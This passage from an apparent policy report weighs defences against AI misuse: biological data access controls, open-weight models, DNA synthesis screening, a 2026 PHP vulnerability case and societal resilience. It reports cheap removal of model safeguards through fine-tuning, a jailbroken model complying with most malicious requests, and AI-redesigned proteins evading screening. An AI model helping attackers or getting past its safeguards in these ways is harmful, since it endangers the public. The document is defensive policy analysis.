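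Maiwald's results partly answer this objection. Removing every viral protein barely affected the models' work on other proteins, so even a broad restriction need not damage biology in general. But it would damage work on viruses, including vaccine design. According to the National Academies, for example, nobody can identify data whose removal would stop a model from predicting what makes a virus more virulent but still let it predict whether a vaccine made from a modified virus is harmless.

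Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels rest on an untested assumption that a model needs a particular type of data to gain the matching ability. Some models can already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. If that approach keeps improving, restricting laboratory measurements will achieve less. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* supports such restrictions but says that nobody is doing the experiments to confirm that they would buy time. Maiwald's study begins to test this, but its filters removed only protein sequences, not the laboratory measurements that the highest levels would cover.

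The rules would also be hard to word. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", yet their own draft levels use the same phrase. They leave the board to turn the levels into objective rules. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even scientists who want stricter rules complained about vague wording in a new American policy on risky pathogen experiments, which produce much of this data.

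An outbreak would be the hardest test of data access controls. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and companies were using the early data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions during a significant outbreak. But *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, points out that a panel would have had to decide whether to lift them before anyone knew how serious the virus was. An automatic exemption for any newly discovered human virus would avoid the delay but release the kind of data the rules are meant to protect.

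Finally, a dataset that one country restricts can still be available from another. Bloomfield and colleagues say the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

### The case for open weights

Governments could instead restrict open-weight models. Gomes argues that this may make AI less safe, because people who lose access to them will turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and providers abroad, where the authorities can see less of what they do.

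Restriction would also be hardest on countries that can't train their own models. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chips AI needs. For many other countries, adapting a published model is one of the few ways to use AI without depending on a foreign company.

Gomes accepts that users can strip the safeguards from open models but points out that closed ones have a similar weakness. In the $0.20 experiment, researchers removed the safeguards from one of OpenAI's closed models through the company's fine-tuning service. Gomes would therefore leave the weights open and put the controls in the chips that run them.

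There is little evidence that restrictions drive people to use AI in secret. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That suggests office workers ignore bans on convenient products, but it is little evidence of how people planning an attack would behave. The tools were also public services, whose operators can at least keep records. Nobody can monitor a model that runs on a private machine, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) lists this among the gaps that no single measure can close.

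The comparison with closed models also leaves out that a company selling fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data, test the altered model and switch it off. Controls in chips would have to cover the laptops and gaming graphics cards that people already own, a difficulty Gomes recognises.

Gomes's argument against restrictions by a single country is stronger. If American companies stopped publishing weights, people could still download Chinese models that are only months behind the best closed ones. The restriction would then do considerable harm to honest users and barely hinder attackers. This argument is weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has yet, because publishing its weights can't be undone.

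Open biology tools that could help an attacker can also help scientists design antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. According to Rosetta Commons, many scientists think these tools help defenders more than attackers. Researchers with little money depend on free software to study the diseases around them. An attacker with a design still has to make it work in a laboratory, which AI does not make easy, and companies that make DNA to order can screen requests.

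A compromise is to hold back only the most dangerous tools and data. NTI proposed in January 2026 that access to biological AI tools should depend on each tool's risk, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers have less reason to worry about publishing a filtered model if the data needed to undo the filter is controlled. In that case, restricting a small amount of data would let developers release more model weights openly.

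Filtering the training data could work for abilities that depend on rare laboratory results. It is much less promising for hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so a developer who filtered out everything useful to a hacker would be left with a model that could hardly program. The relevant code is also public, and a model can practise on test machines without anyone supplying new data.

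## Defences that work when capable models are widely available

Secrecy, export controls and filtered training data are all meant to keep something from an attacker. Other defences still work against an attacker who already has a capable model. For example, a hospital can fix a flaw in its software, and it can keep backups so that a successful attack does less damage.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) calls such measures *adaptation*, meaning anything that reduces the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. The paper recommends adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, because controls block helpful uses as well as harmful ones and become less feasible as more companies develop AI.

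### Who pays for safety methods

Some defences make AI models themselves safer, such as training techniques, tests for dangerous behaviour and programs that check a model's answers. Any developer can copy a published method, but this also gives each developer a reason to let somebody else pay to develop it.

Suppose a new safety test costs $2 million to develop and would be worth $200,000 to each of 50 developers. The test would be worth $10 million in total, but no single developer would gain enough to pay for it. Samuelson's 1954 paper gives the general rule. If party i gains bᵢ from a little more of a non-rival good, and that extra amount costs c, then it is worth producing whenever

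b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c

A party acting alone will pay for a defence only if its own benefit, bᵢ, is greater than the cost, c. Underfunding is probably worse for AI safety than for most shared software, because much of the benefit goes to people who neither build nor buy AI.

Governments can fill part of the gap. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models. Some companies also give tools away. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for instance, are small open-weight models that check questions and answers for harmful content.

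### Which methods developers adopt

The most widely copied safety method also made models more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two results is better. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Most chatbot developers now use some version of the method.

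Chinese developers have adopted Western safety methods too. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 credits Anthropic's *constitutional AI*, in which a model judges answers against written principles. DeepSeek used it mainly to improve answers to questions that a program can't mark as right or wrong. In 2025 the company also published R1's results on several safety tests written by other groups.

Models developed with the same methods and tests can still differ in safety. In September 2025 CAISI reported that a version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Those models are now old, but the gap shows how much safety depends on the effort a developer puts into applying a published method.

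Tests for the most serious dangers had spread less. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, found in July 2025 that only three of seven leading developers reported substantial testing for abilities that could help with biological or computer attacks. All three were American or British. Such tests cost money and don't improve the product.

Laws can supply the missing incentive. Under a 2024 Chinese standard, developers of public chatbots should check that their models refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Much of the standard concerns political content, so it encourages companies to build refusals but may not make them test whether their models help with weapons.

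### Developers who want a safeguard and users who don't

Publishing a safety method helps developers who want a safe model. Whether the safeguard then stays in place depends on who runs the model and what they want it to do.

| Situation | Who wants the safeguard | Does a published method help? |
|---|---|---|
| A model might delete a user's files by mistake | Developer and user | Yes, if the developer adopts it |
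| A customer asks a hosted model for help with an attack | Developer only | Yes, because the developer runs the model |
| Someone with a copy of the weights wants help with an attack | Developer only | Very little, because the user can remove the safeguard |

Free safety methods are most useful against accidents. A business that downloads an open-weight model to handle its accounts has no reason to undo the training that stops the model from making reckless payments, but a criminal can undo the same model's refusals for less than a dollar.

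### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Website owners want their protection to work, so software patches should spread more easily than safeguards against a model's own user. A recent emergency tested this on a large scale.

PHP is a free programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of them. If a request reached its memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave incomplete data behind and later treat it as valid.

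Auditors had found this flaw in 2024. But the security team could not agree on a fix, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The options risked breaking existing websites, creating new ways to crash them or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. Nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to run commands, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work. Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months.

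PHP has the usual problem of a public good. Much of the web depends on it, yet *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. One of them has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team reaches a verdict. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the foundation employing the contractors wants companies that run on PHP to pay for the language's security.

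An AI-assisted audit made the problem urgent. The security firm Calif was examining PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, describes how Calif asked for an urgent meeting after building a small working attack. ("RCE" stands for remote code execution, the ability to run commands on someone else's machine.)

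The maintainers kept the flaws secret while they prepared the fix, but word got out. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's account of attacks on its decoy servers, which supplies some of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Calif's findings alarm the maintainers |
| 17 October | Somebody tries the attack on an Amazon decoy server |
| 21 October, 02:00 UTC | Attack code appears, 12 hours before the planned release of the fix |
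| 21 October | PHP releases the fix |
| 23 October | Details of another serious flaw become public |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

### Installing the fix

Anyone could download the fix for the two PHP flaws, but each server's operator had to install it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed. Meanwhile, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

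If a million separate operators each need two hours to test and install an update, they spend two million hours in total, or about 1,000 years of full-time work, even if the fix took little work to write. Central management greatly reduces this work. For example, the hosting company DreamHost updated its whole network, so its customers did not have to install the fix themselves.

Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older receive no official fix, so owners of servers running them have to upgrade, which may break the website, or find a fix elsewhere. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers were running outdated versions.

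The October fix was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November release had to correct it, so operators who had patched promptly in October had to patch again. Another flaw had been public since 23 October, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) says its fix was due in the same November release. That left attackers nearly four weeks to use the flaw.

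### What attackers managed to do

By 26 October, one laboratory's decoys and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the flaws, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity saw 35 attacks succeed, but the decoys they hit were configured to make success easy. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to a break-in at a European government agency.

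*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign against firewalls that run PHP and attributed it to a Chinese group. The attackers started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 and broke into 24. On 22 of these, they only installed a way to return later. They went further with the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

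Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) reports 25 compromised servers and signs that the attackers used AI tools, including an installed copy of Anthropic's Claude Code. The attackers also needed a second flaw, in the Linux operating system, to take full control.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, concluded at the end of October that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. The patch was only part of the reason, because the flaws were also hard to exploit. Tsai cites the computer scientist Steve Bagley, who explains that the attack relies on reaching the same "slot" on a server several times, and that other visitors' requests disturb the order on a busy website. Dream's attackers had tailored their code to particular versions of one firewall.

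That difficulty may not last. The security company Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased attack that works reliably on ordinary servers. If someone publishes a similar one, every unpatched server will be in danger.

### When a patch helps the attacker

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. Suppose that every five days, half of the servers that are still unpatched install the update. If attackers need 20 days to turn the update into a working attack, about 6% of servers are still exposed when they finish. If AI cuts this to two days, 76% are still exposed. To get back to 6%, operators would have to install updates ten times as fast.

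The faster attack is plausible, since GLM-5.3 has already done this with Firefox's fixes. AI could also test and install updates, which would replace some of the scarce labour with computing power. But operators would have to trust AI to change systems that hospitals and banks depend on.

Goemans and colleagues warn of *monoculture*, in which a few AI models become dominant and a subtle flaw in one of them appears everywhere. Defenders who use the same model to search for weaknesses may all miss the same ones. PHP shows both the danger and the benefit of shared software, because so many websites use it that one flaw endangered them and one fix could protect most of the web.

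### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to make a virus needs materials and laboratory work as well as information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear controls were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Biology has a weaker physical bottleneck, but many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Those companies can screen each order whatever AI model the customer has used. Screening restricts access to a physical product without restricting the model.

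The customer sends the DNA sequence they want as text. The seller's software compares it with a database of sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. Different DNA sequences can code for the same protein, so the software also translates the order into the proteins it might produce and compares those. Each order has six possible translations, because a cell could read either of DNA's two strands from three starting positions. The software flags an order if it matches a dangerous organism more closely than it matches any harmless relative.

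The seller also checks who the customer is. If the software flags an order, a specialist asks what it is for, and the answer is usually legitimate research, such as work on a vaccine. Any seller can copy the software, but specialists can't be copied, and checking orders takes up their time. If a company gets 100,000 orders a year, the software flags 1% of them and each flagged order takes half an hour to check, the company needs 500 hours of expert time a year.

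Stricter screening takes more of that time. American guidance long recommended that sellers look for matches at least 200 DNA letters long, and under a 2024 federal framework, that minimum was to drop to 50 in October 2026. Checking for shorter matches makes it harder to hide a dangerous sequence in small pieces, but it produces more false alarms.

### Gaps in DNA screening

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium promise to screen their orders, and the consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. A customer who expects a refusal can look for a seller outside the group. Each company also sees only its own orders, so it may not recognise that an order is part of a larger dangerous project. Sellers could share records of suspicious orders, but this would reveal customers' confidential research.

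Benchtop machines let a laboratory make its own DNA. In 2023 NTI expected such machines to produce sequences of 5,000–7,000 letters within two to five years. A manufacturer can build screening into the machine, but the owner could try to disable it, as with any safeguard on hardware the owner holds. But many machines need the manufacturer's own chemical cartridges, so the manufacturer can stop supplying an owner it distrusts.

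Tests have found weak screening even among companies that sell DNA by post. With the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless separately, and turning them into a virus would have taken further skilled work. But the result suggests that a supplier's promise to screen orders offers little protection unless someone tests the screening.

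AI can also produce sequences that look unfamiliar to screening software. A team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, creating more than 70,000 variants that might still work, according to computer predictions. Screening programs missed many of them. The team and the programs' makers wrote a software update before publishing the problem in *Science* in October 2025. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would be dangerous.

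Like a software patch, that update was easy to copy, and it had to reach only a small number of screening programs and sellers, whereas PHP's maintainers had to reach most of the web.

By early 2026 neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the European Union had a law in force requiring every seller to screen.

| | Rule or proposal | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Framework of 2024, which President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace in May 2025 | Researchers with federal funding, who would have to buy from sellers that screen |
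| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Sellers of DNA and makers of benchtop machines, if the act becomes law |

Trump's order gave officials 90 days to produce a replacement, and they missed the deadline. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory for American sellers. Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for specialists and make customers wait while competitors do neither. A law removes that disadvantage within one country, but customers can still order from abroad.

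### The case for resilience

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should focus on preparing for dangerous capabilities to spread. She distinguishes between slowing the most advanced developers and keeping a fixed capability away from everyone. Export controls can limit how many groups build the largest computing clusters, but they can't stop someone from putting eight graphics chips in a basement. As costs fall, eight chips will eventually be enough for any fixed capability.

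Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon required less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent controls on a given AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner therefore calls the time before a capability spreads an *adaptation buffer*:

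buffer = (date the capability is widely available) − (date defenders can clearly foresee it)

Keeping new models private for a while gives defenders more time by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, and better forecasting does so by warning them earlier. If open-weight models are six months behind the leading models, and tests give three months' warning before the first model has the capability, defenders have nine months. Toner suggests using such time to help power and water companies improve their security, put the best AI into defensive software, and stockpile protective equipment.

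A nine-month buffer is long enough to write a patch but may be too short to change an institution. Any buffer is useful only if somebody has the money and authority to act during it. PHP's maintainers had about two years' notice of one flaw and still finished in a rush. The US government published its DNA screening framework in 2024 and was rewriting it a year later.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of its effects. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right that organisations adapt slowly, this may delay harmful uses of AI, but it will also delay defences, and criminal gangs can adopt new tools without a procurement process.

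### Attacks that spread faster than defences

Toner accepts that resilience may fail. AI could advance so quickly that several new threats arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The second case would leave no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights and would only need to copy the technique. Toner also limits the argument to people misusing AI, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

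A pandemic is the clearest example of an attack that could outrun its defence. Suppose doctors discover a new virus when 100 people have it, and infections double every three days. After t days the number of infections is

100 × 2^(t/3)

If nothing slows the spread, it reaches about 100 million after 60 days. The first large COVID-19 vaccination campaigns began about eleven months after scientists shared the virus's genome. An international coalition that funds vaccines wants to cut this delay to 100 days, which would still be too late in this example.

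There is a strong argument for trying to withhold the most dangerous biological capabilities, even if the barrier will eventually fail, because a year's delay could prevent a disaster that no later measure would undo. The argument is weaker for fraud or ordinary hacking, where victims can often recover and defenders learn from each attack.

A society can build resilience against a pandemic before a vaccine exists. If masks, cleaner indoor air and fewer gatherings lengthened the doubling time from three days to ten, there would be about 6,400 infections after 60 days and 100,000 after 100. These measures work against many airborne diseases, so a government can prepare them without knowing which virus will come.

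Every extra mask costs money to make, whereas anyone can copy a software patch. Equipping ten million essential workers with $20 reusable masks would cost $200 million, and equipping another ten million would cost another $200 million. Factories cannot produce that many masks quickly, so they have to be in storage before an outbreak starts.
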